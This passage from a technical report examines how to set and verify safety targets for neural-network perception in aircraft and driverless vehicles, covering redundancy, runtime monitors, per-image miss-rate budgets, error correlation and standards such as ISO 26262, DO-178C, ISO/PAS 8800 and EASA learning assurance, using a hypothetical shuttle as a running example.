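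To multiply failure rates here, a team must show that the correlation between its channels is below 0.001, which takes nearly 4 million labelled demands even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the pair directly, to show that both channels fail together less than once in a million demands, takes about 3 million demands without a joint failure. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem. A team can make more modest use of redundancy by assuming dependence from the start. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) offers a beta-binomial model for setting each channel's test target. Unlike the ordinary binomial model, it allows for dependent sensor errors.

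### A learned function with a simple monitor

Developers can have a network do the difficult work and a simpler device keep it within limits, instead of having two channels do the same job. In the Simplex architecture, a trusted controller takes over when a monitor finds that the complex controller is no longer safe to follow. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) gives another reason to keep the two apart: neural networks usually run on large software frameworks and full operating systems, with much third-party code not written to safety standards.

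*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) applies the pattern to a network that finds runways for an autonomous aircraft. Its illustrative hazard assessment rates "runway not detected" as only major, with DAL C and a limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach. The network does not operate the controls, and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output. That rating covers a missed runway, but a runway reported in the wrong place could corrupt the aircraft's estimate of its own position. Durand and colleagues rate an erroneous latitude as hazardous, with a limit of $10^{-7}$. If the network reported a misleading position once in 10,000 approaches, the monitors could miss no more than one in 1,000 of those errors to meet that limit.

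How much a monitor can catch depends on what goes wrong. For the shuttle, the possibilities look like this:

| Problem | What a simple monitor can check |
|---|---|
| The network stops or the image freezes | Time since the last new output or image |
| Heavy snow, outside the ODD | A separate weather or visibility sensor |
| A reported person jumps 5 m in a tenth of a second | Physical limits on movement |
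| The network is unsure what it sees | The confidence score |
| The network misses a person in an ordinary image | Nothing in the network's output |

Abbaspour and colleagues propose a confidence check for their hands-off driving example. If the software's confidence that the car is on a suitable road drops below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. This check suits software that always produces a confidence score. A pedestrian detector scores only the people it reports, so a person it misses gets no score.

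Critics can fairly object that no simple monitor could detect a missed pedestrian, since a device able to do so would itself be a pedestrian detector. Paul and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They note that it is usually impossible to judge whether an output for a new image is correct without information beyond the training data, and they leave such errors for downstream equipment to catch.

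The radar brake avoids the objection because it has an easier task. It only checks whether the path is empty, using data that the network has not processed. This causes more false alarms, because a bollard or an overhanging branch can also trigger it. People also reflect radar much more weakly than parked cars do, so the radar may still miss a child between two vans. At 10 km/h the shuttle stops within 2.4 m, compared with 13 m at 30 km/h, and short-range sensors can check the shorter distance with far fewer objects to cause errors. The makers could therefore set a low speed limit near crossings and rely on a monitor that would be inadequate at 30 km/h.

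A monitor also has to be quick. If the radar first detects a person 20 m ahead, a shuttle at full speed can travel 7 m before it must brake, which gives the monitor about 0.8 seconds to decide. In the runway study, the alarm comes only after ten cycles of disagreement. At an assumed ten cycles a second, that takes one second, during which an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s with its nose 2° off line would drift 2 m sideways.

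### When the vehicle cannot simply stop

A monitor is useful only if the vehicle can respond safely to its alarm. For the shuttle, the safe response is usually to stop. It brakes when the network and the radar disagree, without having to determine which is right. This replaces a possible death with a blocked lane or, at worst, a passenger's fall.

An aircraft that has just touched down still has to be steered, and Paul and colleagues rate loss of the correction data as catastrophic, the same as misleading data. A monitor that shuts off a suspect network therefore replaces one catastrophic condition with another, which is why aircraft carry more channels. Two channels can reveal a disagreement, but continuing to operate requires either a third channel to show which one is wrong or two channels that can each detect their own faults. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, an older version of the circular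 on system safety, warns that backups, isolation or failure warnings are seldom adequate on their own.

In the runway design, for example, the aircraft loses all its correction data if sudden fog or glare makes the input filters of all three units reject their images at once. The filters, which are meant to protect against misleading data, are then a common cause of data loss. Guidance from a radio beam or motion sensors might solve this, but another camera would not.

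Cars sometimes face the same difficulty. A car that stops in a motorway lane or a tunnel may be hit from behind, and a shuttle that stops on tram tracks endangers everyone aboard. Moving to a safer place can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, but its system had not correctly determined where she was, and the taxi dragged her about 6 m as it tried to pull over to safety.

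The shuttle's team should therefore list "stops" as a hazardous event in the worksheet and rate it for every part of the route. If the shuttle needs another 10 m to clear a tram crossing, that takes about seven seconds at 5 km/h. During that time the radar may be the only channel protecting pedestrians, although the makers developed it assuming it would share that task. Its hardware is very unlikely to fail in those seven seconds, but it is no less likely than before to miss a person who steps out, except as far as the lower speed helps.

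## Turning a safety target into a required model accuracy

The shuttle's makers have to tell the people who train the network how many pedestrians it may miss, however they arrange their channels. The safety assessment sets a limit per operating hour, but the training team measures the share of test images the network gets wrong. To convert the hourly limit into an error rate on images, the makers have to assign the network a probability of failure, which neither industry does for ordinary software.

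### A failure probability for something that never varies

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines for airborne software and electronic hardware intentionally avoid failure probabilities. Engineers divide a quantitative safety objective among the hardware items only. They assign software a development assurance level (DAL) instead and leave its errors out of the fault tree. ISO 26262 makes much the same distinction between hardware and software. Software repeats an error whenever it receives the triggering input, and developers should fix known errors rather than count them.

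A trained network with fixed parameters is just as repeatable. Pai's case for giving it a probability anyway is that the inputs arrive at random. Let $f(x)$ be the network's answer to an input $x$, and $\Pr(x)$ the frequency with which that input turns up in service. The probability of failure is then the combined frequency of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x \,:\, f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

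Suppose a camera could capture only 1,000 different images of a sign, all equally likely, and the network gets 100 of them wrong. It will always get the same 100 wrong, but for anyone who doesn't know which image is coming next, the probability of an error is one in ten. Pai shows that for a yes-or-no task this probability equals the generalisation error, which is the expected share of wrong answers on new inputs. Developers already estimate that share whenever they run a network on test images.

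The argument formally applies to ordinary software too, which also gives fixed answers to inputs that arrive at random, but there is a practical difference. Developers of conventional software expect to remove the errors they find, and the ones they don't find are usually too rare to measure. A neural network's misses are common enough to count, and its developers know they cannot remove them all. The rare failures that matter most are harder to count. Zhao (2020) observes that deep learning makes probabilistic measures more important while making the probability of a critical failure very hard to estimate.

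The formula also shows that the failure probability depends on how often the network encounters each condition. At an airport where the 100 difficult images are twice as common, the same network misses one sign image in five. For this reason, Pai wants the operational design domain (ODD) to describe how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are allowed. If the mix of conditions drifts over the years, the failure probability changes even if the network doesn't.

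### From one missed sign to twelve images

Pai's example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network checks the images for the "no entry" signs that mark prohibited areas. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the example. The pilots are supposed to watch for signs anyway, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

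The fault tree allots $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to signs that the network misses. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Pai states the result per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per sign, and the rest of the calculation uses it that way.

The network doesn't have to recognise the sign in every image. As the aircraft approaches, the network examines 12 images, and a simple counting rule confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The machine-learned component therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on 7 or more images. Let $p$ be the share of sign images that the network misses. If each image is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives

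$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

At $p = 0.1$, the probability of exactly seven misses is $4.68 \times 10^{-5}$. Exactly eight misses add $0.32 \times 10^{-5}$, and the remaining terms add about $0.02 \times 10^{-5}$. The total is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit. The total reaches the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at a miss rate of about 0.124, so the 0.1 that Pai specifies leaves some margin.

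So a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is apparently good enough for a system that may overlook one sign in 5,000. The counting rule does most of the work, and the permitted miss rate depends heavily on how the designers set it:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that lose the sign | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |

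Pai reads the first and last values off a graph as 0.177 and 0.087, which are slightly too lenient. At 0.177, the component would miss $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of signs.

A lower threshold makes the network's task easier but also makes false alerts more likely. If the network wrongly reported a sign in a tenth of empty images, with errors again independent between images, the rule would confirm a non-existent sign in about 0.05% of 12-image sequences with a threshold of six and about 0.4% with a threshold of five. Pai's calculation leaves out false alerts and assumes that nothing in view resembles a sign. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

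One of the derived requirements doesn't work if developers take it literally. Pai caps the share of misses within a single 12-image sequence at 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation, which permits two misses but not three. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 that behaved exactly as the binomial model assumes would break this rule on 11% of signs while easily meeting the safety objective.

### How many test images the developers need

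Nobody can measure the true miss rate, because that would take every image the camera will ever see. Developers measure the rate on a test set and need to know how far off it might be. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. If $R$ is the true miss rate, $\hat R$ the measured one and $n$ the number of independent samples, then

$$P\left(|R - \hat R| > \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

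keeps the chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ below $\delta$. The gap between the specified rate of 0.1 and the tolerable rate of 0.124 is 0.024. Pai takes half of it as a safety margin, so $\epsilon = 0.012$, and sets $\delta = 0.001$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2} = \frac{7.601}{0.000288} \approx 26{,}393$$

If the network misses a tenth of these images, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. According to the binomial sum, the component would then miss about one sign in 10,000, which is half the limit.

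Hoeffding's inequality assumes almost nothing about the data, so it is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would require only about 6,800 images at the same tolerance and confidence. Under either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images. The inequality still requires the samples to be independent and drawn from the same mix of conditions the network will meet in service.

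### The earlier version of the same case

Pai took the braking system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), a study by engineers at the Technical University of Munich and a NASA contractor. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution, required five detections rather than six, and calculated a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per image.

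The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each is unlikely to fail. Neither condition holds with 12 images and a miss rate of one in five, and Pai notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged the binomial as more precise. Under their five-detection rule, a miss rate of 0.19 gives $4 \times 10^{-4}$ missed signs in the binomial sum, twice the limit. The choice of distribution doesn't explain why 0.19 is too high, because for eight or more misses out of 12, the Poisson would permit a miss rate of only about 0.13, compared with 0.172 for the binomial. Something else in their calculation must account for the high figure. Pai's figure of 0.124 is lower than 0.172 because Pai requires a sixth detection.

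Pai also corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, and their functional hazard assessment (FHA) listed only unnecessary alerts as malfunctions. Pai classes a missing alert as a malfunction too, because it can happen while every part of the system is switched on and healthy. The distinction matters because the crew can learn from a self-test that a system has stopped working, but a system that has just missed a sign would pass the test.

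Dmitriev and colleagues placed the counting rule in the braking controller. Pai moves it into the machine-learned component because the network's misses have no effect until the rule has processed them. Both versions of the fault tree include poor network performance as a cause of failure. This departs from accepted practice, since ARP4761A uses fault trees only for hardware failures. Pai defends the departure by arguing that a fault tree can include any event with a probability, and that poor performance has one under the definition above.

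### Twelve images of the same sign

The calculation depends on the 12 images being independent, but they aren't, because they all show the same sign in the same light and weather. A network that fails to recognize the sign in the first image will probably have trouble with the second.

Pai's figures allow a rough estimate of how close together the images are. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and must detect the sign from at most 85 m away. It covers 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

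Engineers at the Swiss company Daedalean, working with the FAA, measured how long errors persist in a related task, estimating where a runway lies in a camera image (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*). On average, between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds had to pass before the network's errors could count as uncorrelated. These were geometric errors rather than missed detections, and they came from approaches in the training data, so the figure may not apply to missed signs. But if sign misses persist for even half as long, the 12 images amount to little more than one independent trial.

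In every row of the table, the network misses exactly a tenth of all images, so it would meet Pai's image-level requirement.

| How the misses are spread | Share of signs missed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | a quarter |
| 1% of signs stand in glare, where the network misses half the images | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 20 times |
| All 12 images of a sign fail together or none does | 0.1 | 500 times |
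| A sign has either seven misses or none | 0.17 | 860 times |

The last row is artificial, but it shows that complete dependence isn't the worst case, because a sequence with 12 misses has five more than it takes to fail. In the second row, which is the realistic one, a single bad condition affecting one sign in a hundred puts the system far outside its limit, even if the images within that condition are independent. To stay within the limit, only about one sign in 670 could have images that all fail or succeed together, even if everything else were independent.

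Assuming independence also makes strict targets look easy to meet. If a missed sign were hazardous rather than minor, its limit might be $10^{-7}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 2,000 times stricter. Under the binomial sum, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.04. A threefold reduction in the network's miss rate would not credibly make the system 2,000 times safer.

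### Whether Pai's reply is enough

Pai concedes that successive answers are not independent, so the condition for using the binomial model is not met. He replies that developers may use the model only to set requirements, not to verify them. They have to test the finished component on real image sequences, with all their correlations, against every requirement in the list, including the one at the top, that the component shall miss fewer than $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of signs.

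This is a fair description of how engineers use budgets. A designer needs a starting figure for the network, and 0.1 is a better first guess than an arbitrary number. If the sequence tests then go badly, the designer tightens the figure.

Pai also claims that any network verified to meet the requirements derived from random behaviour will meet the safety objective. The argument is that random behaviour lies between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, so these requirements are the "tolerable worst-case". This doesn't follow for the image-level requirements. All four networks in the table meet them, but three miss the objective by a factor of 20 or more.

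The sign-level requirement is the one that protects the crew, and testing it takes much more work. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of signs, the developers need about 15,000 independent encounters with no misses. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights. The 26,393 images from Hoeffding's inequality are not enough. If they came in sequences of 12, they would cover only about 2,200 signs, and even if the component missed none of those, its true miss rate could still be as high as seven times the limit.

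The binomial calculation is therefore useful for deciding when a network is ready for serious testing, but it provides almost no evidence that the network is safe. For a minor failure condition, with pilots looking out of the window, an authority might reasonably accept a rough budget followed by a few thousand recorded encounters. The approach gets much weaker as severity rises, because the budget becomes less believable and direct testing becomes impractical.

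### Working upwards from measured errors

Like Pai, Balduzzi and colleagues at Daedalean included poor performance in their fault tree, which lists a run of consecutive missed detections as one cause of an unannounced loss of landing guidance. For the network that locates the runway, though, they started from measured errors instead of deriving a permitted error from a safety target. They put statistical bounds on those errors and set out to feed simulated errors of that size through the rest of the system to see how far wrong the aircraft's estimated position could be.

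The network estimates six quantities, such as the angle between the runway's edges, and its uncertainty about each. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the estimated uncertainty and find that the results roughly follow a normal distribution. They calculate that with a million test images, the true average of these scaled errors would almost certainly lie within 0.029 of the measured average. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, at six images a second, and labeling them would take 20 professional annotators about six weeks.

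They didn't have a million images, so for the example they assumed that a set of that size would have given the same values as their smaller one. They also excluded a runway on which the errors were clearly biased, probably because of a lack of training data. Excluding it is understandable in a demonstration, but a safety assessment needs to include runways that the network handles badly.

Correlation between errors also weakens this calculation. If errors persist for three seconds, 46 hours of video contains around 55,000 independent samples instead of a million, and the margin widens from 0.029 to about 0.12. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter used to smooth the position estimates assumes independent errors, and they recommend either including the correlation in the analysis or choosing a filter designed for it. Their bounds also describe only the average and spread of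 the errors, while accidents come from extreme errors. They report that the errors depart from the normal distribution mostly in the extremes.

Daedalean's approach has the advantage of accounting for the size of an error, whereas Pai's covers only hits and misses. A half-degree error in an angle may not matter when the aircraft is close to the runway and well aligned with it, but may matter a great deal when the aircraft is far off to one side. Pai lists problems whose output is a quantity rather than a yes or no as future work.

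Durand and colleagues combine a top-down target with a bottom-up measurement. Their runway detector is allowed to fail in at most one approach out of 10,000. They estimated its failure probability with an algorithm that chooses which simulated distances and glide slopes to test next. They deliberately stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations, and got $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 58 times the limit. Among other remedies, they suggest switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would comply. In terms of the formula for $P_{\text{fail}}$, this changes which inputs the network receives but not the network itself. But Durand and colleagues appear to compare the chance of failing at one sampled position with a limit for a whole approach, during which the camera takes hundreds of images. Some rule has to connect the two, as the six-out-of-twelve rule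 does for Pai.

A simpler option is to set the permitted error rate by severity instead of deriving it. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, counts how often a network's error exceeds a safety threshold. The limit is 10% if the worst resulting failure is minor and 5% if it is major. Both limits are reduced by a margin to allow for differences between test data and data in service. Dalla Corte calls these values ambitious but achievable and says they must be combined with monitoring and other safeguards.

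From minor to major failures, aviation's probability limit becomes 100 times stricter but Dalla Corte's ceiling only halves, so the ceilings are not proportional to the safety targets. Unlike Pai's method, the thesis also sets a separate limit for difficult conditions. Developers sort the test data into groups, for example by light and visibility, and identify the worst ones. The limit for each of these is 15% for a minor failure and 7.5% for a major one. If a group exceeds its limit, the developers have to exclude those conditions from the ODD or retrain the network. Adding this check would make Pai's requirements considerably stronger, because it would catch the glare in the table above, where the network misses half the images but the overall average still looks fine.

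### Starting from a safety goal

All of these aviation methods can use a target probability from the top of a fault tree. Under ISO 26262, the shuttle's team starts instead from a safety goal, such as "the shuttle shall not hit a person in its path", rated ASIL D. For software, that rating gives the team a list of methods but no target probability. The team can't use the standard's target of $10^{-8}$ per hour because it applies only to hardware.

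Researchers in the car industry have worked on this question since at least 2018, mostly using pedestrian detection. Pai reviews several papers by Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof and colleagues. One describes a structured process for finding validation targets, the evidence needed to show that a function is safe when nothing has broken. Another applies this thinking to pedestrians at crossings and derives requirements for the network's performance and robustness.

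A third sets out the argument as a contract, in which the component guarantees a stated level of performance provided that its inputs satisfy stated assumptions, for instance about the operating environment. Later work by Burton and colleagues uses subjective logic, a way of calculating with degrees of belief and ignorance, to express confidence that the component fulfils the contract. This is useful because a miss rate measured on a doubtful test set deserves less trust than the same rate measured on a good one, and Pai's single figure of 0.1 doesn't show the difference.

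Pai criticizes these papers for giving example values and explaining the choice of metric but saying little about how the values follow from a safety objective. This criticism seems reasonable, though part of the cause is that the papers don't start with a top-level probability, so there is nothing to derive the values from.

Developers can apply Pai's method to cars because ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, leaves them to set their own limit for the remaining risk, and they can express that limit as a rate. They also need four things that were already available in the aircraft case: how often the function has to work, how likely the other safeguards are to catch a miss, how many images are available before it is too late, and how road conditions are distributed.

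For the shuttle, the makers chose a limit of $10^{-8}$ per operating hour for missed pedestrians. Suppose that ten people an hour step into its path, and that the radar brake fails to react to 1% of the people whom the network misses. This has to be the radar's miss rate for those people in particular, since its average over everyone would be too favourable if both channels find the same scenes hard. If every joint miss is fatal, the share of people that the network may miss is

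$$q = \frac{10^{-8}}{10 \times 0.01} = 10^{-7}$$

or one in ten million. Next comes the step to single images. If the camera can first see a person at 30 m and the shuttle needs 13 m to stop, the network has about two seconds at 30 km/h, which at ten images a second means 20 images. With a rule that requires detections in 10 of the 20, the binomial sum permits a miss rate of about 0.08 per image.

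That answer is useless because it implies that a network that misses people in one image out of twelve is fit for a driverless vehicle. If just one person in a million is invisible to the network throughout those two seconds, say in dark clothing against low sun, the shuttle exceeds its limit tenfold, whatever the miss rate for everyone else. If the network always misses a person in either all 20 images or none, it needs a miss rate of $10^{-7}$ per image. Assuming independence therefore loosens the requirement by a factor of 800,000 here, compared with about 600 in the aircraft case.

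The shuttle's makers should therefore write the requirement per person encountered and give each difficult condition its own limit. They can still give the training team an image-level figure as a working target, as long as they don't use it as proof in the safety argument. They should also work on the other terms of the equation. A radar that misses 0.1% of those people instead of 1% relaxes the network's limit tenfold, and so does a route on which a tenth as many people step out.

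Even so, the developer cannot prove the miss rate directly before the shuttle enters service. Showing a miss rate below $10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence takes about 30 million encounters without a miss. If each shuttle has ten encounters an hour, collecting that many would take about a year with a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, or a century with the ten shuttles a town might run.

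## Assuring how the model is trained and built

The shuttle's makers cannot collect 30 million encounters before service begins, so they need other grounds for trusting the network. Aviation and the car industry had the same problem with conventional software, whose failure rate nobody can calculate, so both rely on disciplined development instead. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), ISO 26262 is based on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. Much of that rigour consists of checking code against a specification, but a trained network has little code to check and little specification to check it against.

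### The software methods of ISO 26262

In 2018, when the first edition of ISO 26262 was still current, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in Part 6, which deals with software. Of these, 32 are good design and coding practices that prevent faults, 15 are ways of checking a design or program by reading or analysing it, and 26 concern testing. The other ten help software detect and survive the faults that remain.

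The two researchers saw two obstacles to using these methods on a network. The first is that perception has no complete specification. A training set can't replace one because it covers only the inputs it contains, rather than every possible input. The second is that nobody can read a network's parameters the way a reviewer reads code.

To measure the damage, they scored the methods for each ASIL $a$:

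$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Here $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works under the obstacle and 0 if it doesn't, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The table gives the averages over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
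| A full specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian network faces both obstacles at once, a case the table does not cover. A method can still apply only if neither obstacle alone rules it out, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain.

An earlier count by the same group seemed more hopeful. It found that 70% of the highly recommended techniques for single software units apply to machine learning directly or after adaptation, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020). Radlak and colleagues object that the figure doesn't show how effective the techniques are against the new kinds of failure. The objection is sound, because a rule against unsafe use of memory applies to the program that runs the shuttle's network, but following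 it won't make the network detect a person in a dark coat.

To address the first obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki proposed a partial specification. For the shuttle, it might include rules that a person stands on the ground, has a height within a certain range and does not vanish between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. Developers can test a network against these rules, but a network can satisfy all of them and still miss people.

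### Coverage and traceability under DO-178C

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets objectives rather than methods, with 71 objectives at DAL A, 62 at DAL C and 26 at DAL D. From DAL C upwards, developers must measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If tests written from the requirements never reach some lines, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

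Code coverage is worthless as a measurement for a neural network. Most of the program is a short routine that multiplies and adds stored numbers, and all of it runs for every image. Where the routine branches, for example to replace negative values with zero, it takes both branches thousands of times while processing one image. A single test can therefore give 100% coverage, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out. A network that fails to detect anyone in a dark coat would get the same coverage score as one that detects everyone.

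For a trained network, traceability fails between the high-level and low-level requirements. DO-178C has developers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Paul and colleagues, following the FAA, regard the algorithm that a network has learned from its data as the equivalent of its low-level requirements. Tracing this algorithm to the onboard code is easy, because the code carries out the learned calculation. The hard step is tracing a high-level requirement, such as "detect people in the path", to an algorithm that developers didn't write.

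The conventional work still applies to the program that runs the network, as the table shows.

| Activity | Program that runs the network | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules and code review | Apply | Nothing that a reviewer can read |
| Tracing requirements to code | Applies | Stops at the network as a whole |
| Structural coverage | Applies | One image gives 100% |
| Tests against requirements | Apply | Apply, but a passed test proves little about similar inputs |
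| Version control | Applies | Applies, and must include data, labels and training settings |
| Detecting and surviving errors | Applies | Applies, through monitors and other channels |

The one new item in this work is converting the trained network for the onboard processor. Developers train the network on powerful computers, then adapt it to a smaller processor, often by rounding its parameters. Suppose the shuttle's network misses people in 7% of images before conversion, and the working target is at most 8%. If rounding adds two percentage points, the onboard network misses people in 9% of images and fails the target, even if every line of the onboard code is correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testing software and hardware components separately can't reveal this failure. The developers have to run the integrated system and compare its answers with those of the original network.

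### What the car industry added: ISO/PAS 8800

Radlak and colleagues note that IEC 61508, the standard on which ISO 26262 is based, recommends against using artificial intelligence. They nevertheless argue against a separate standard for machine learning in cars, because it would take great effort to agree on and might contradict existing standards. Instead, they assign each machine-learning activity to a document that ISO 26262 already requires, starting with the item definition rather than the software.

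In December 2024, ISO published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, and it supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers translate the vehicle's safety requirements into AI safety requirements, which they can check on the trained component. For example, "The shuttle shall not hit a person in its path" might become a limit on how often the component fails to detect people between 13 and 30 m away, with a separate limit for when the sun is low.

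Each dataset has its own life cycle, in which a team writes its requirements, designs it, collects and labels the images, checks the result and maintains it. As with software, the check includes both verification and validation. A dataset may pass verification because it contains the 5,000 images of people in low sun that its requirements call for, yet fail validation because none of those people uses a wheelchair.

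The results go into an assurance argument, a written case that links each claim about the component to its evidence. The argument has to give reasons why the remaining errors are tolerable, since a list of completed activities doesn't show that they are.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to set the acceptance thresholds. In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 and related standards call for rigour throughout the training process but don't prescribe techniques to achieve it.

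### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation replaces the lost evidence with learning assurance, which EASA sets out in a concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of it as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component then performs, generalises and withstands disturbances as required. The first part of the definition applies development assurance to the learning process. The second part is necessary because a network can fail to detect people even if nobody made an error in training it.

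The work follows a W, which is the usual V with a second one for learning. For the shuttle's network, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The developers specify the ODD of the machine-learned component and trace each parameter to the conditions in which the whole vehicle operates.
2. They check that the data are complete, correctly labelled and representative of that domain.
3. They train the network and measure it on independent data. They also have to put a number on how much worse it might do on new inputs, which is the purpose of bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality.
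4. They convert the network for the onboard processor and show that its behaviour has not deteriorated.
5. They test the component within the complete system.

The records must allow an auditor to trace any version of the network back through its training run to the raw data. This restores some traceability, but unlike a trace through conventional code, it shows where the network came from and not why it behaves as it does.

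*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest concept paper, reports that EASA calls the declared operating conditions a "proxy" for the missing trace. An engineer who can't connect an output to a rule can still check whether the input lay within the conditions for which the developers prepared the network. That check is useful after an accident in heavy snow, but it doesn't explain why the shuttle fails to detect someone in dry daylight.

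The term "ODD" can confuse a team that works with both industries. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that car engineers use it for the operating conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the "operational domain". EASA uses "ODD" only for the machine-learned component, where it has to be more detailed and include how often the values occur. For example, "light rain" belongs in the operational domain, while EASA's ODD needs details such as the range of image contrast in light rain and the height in pixels of a person 30 m away.

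Werner and colleagues also observe that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them. EASA has sponsored research on the hardest objectives. Its MLEAP project studied how to show that data are representative and that a network generalises and is robust (EASA, 2026).

The latest final version of the concept paper is Issue 2, from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. A driverless shuttle would count as advanced automation if it were an aircraft. The concept paper is guidance, and AVweb reported that EASA's binding rules were still at the proposal stage in September 2026.

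### The draft standard and its limits

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a standard that would give the US and Europe a common process. The standard, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, adds a layer for the machine-learned component between the system process of ARP4754B and the software and hardware standards, which it leaves unchanged.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. It excludes information security and human factors. Developers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment (FHA), and they can't use the standard if the FHA leads to a level above DAL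 C for the learned item.

The standard is late. EUROCAE at one point aimed for the end of 2025, but the target moved to June 2026 after the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. It also listed a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, which is consistent with a first issue still limited to supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

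If the shuttle's makers treat one death as catastrophic, the cap rules out developing both the camera channel and the radar brake to DAL B. The radar brake has to reach DAL A, with the network at DAL C. Because unnecessary hard braking calls for DAL B, the makers would also have to limit how hard the network alone may brake. Braking at 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² increases the stopping distance from about 13 m to about 21 m, so the network has to detect people sooner.

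Even then, they should ask the authority early whether it accepts the split. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The blog post on the proposed Issue 3 describes a possible exception for applications that make operations safer overall. Their level could be lowered by one, though not for the most catastrophic failures.

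### Failure analysis of the training pipeline

Schmitt and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, adapted a method from car manufacturing, process failure mode and effects analysis (process FMEA), to find where a team's training process could go wrong. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor learning assurance provides a procedure for this. In a process FMEA, a team goes through a production process step by step and asks how each step could fail, what effects the failure would have and how it would be detected. The method does not depend on whether the product is a vehicle or an aircraft.

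They divide machine learning into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest it, validate it, preprocess it, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback. A template lists typical failures and remedies for each. Here are four steps with invented entries for the shuttle:

| Step | Possible failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
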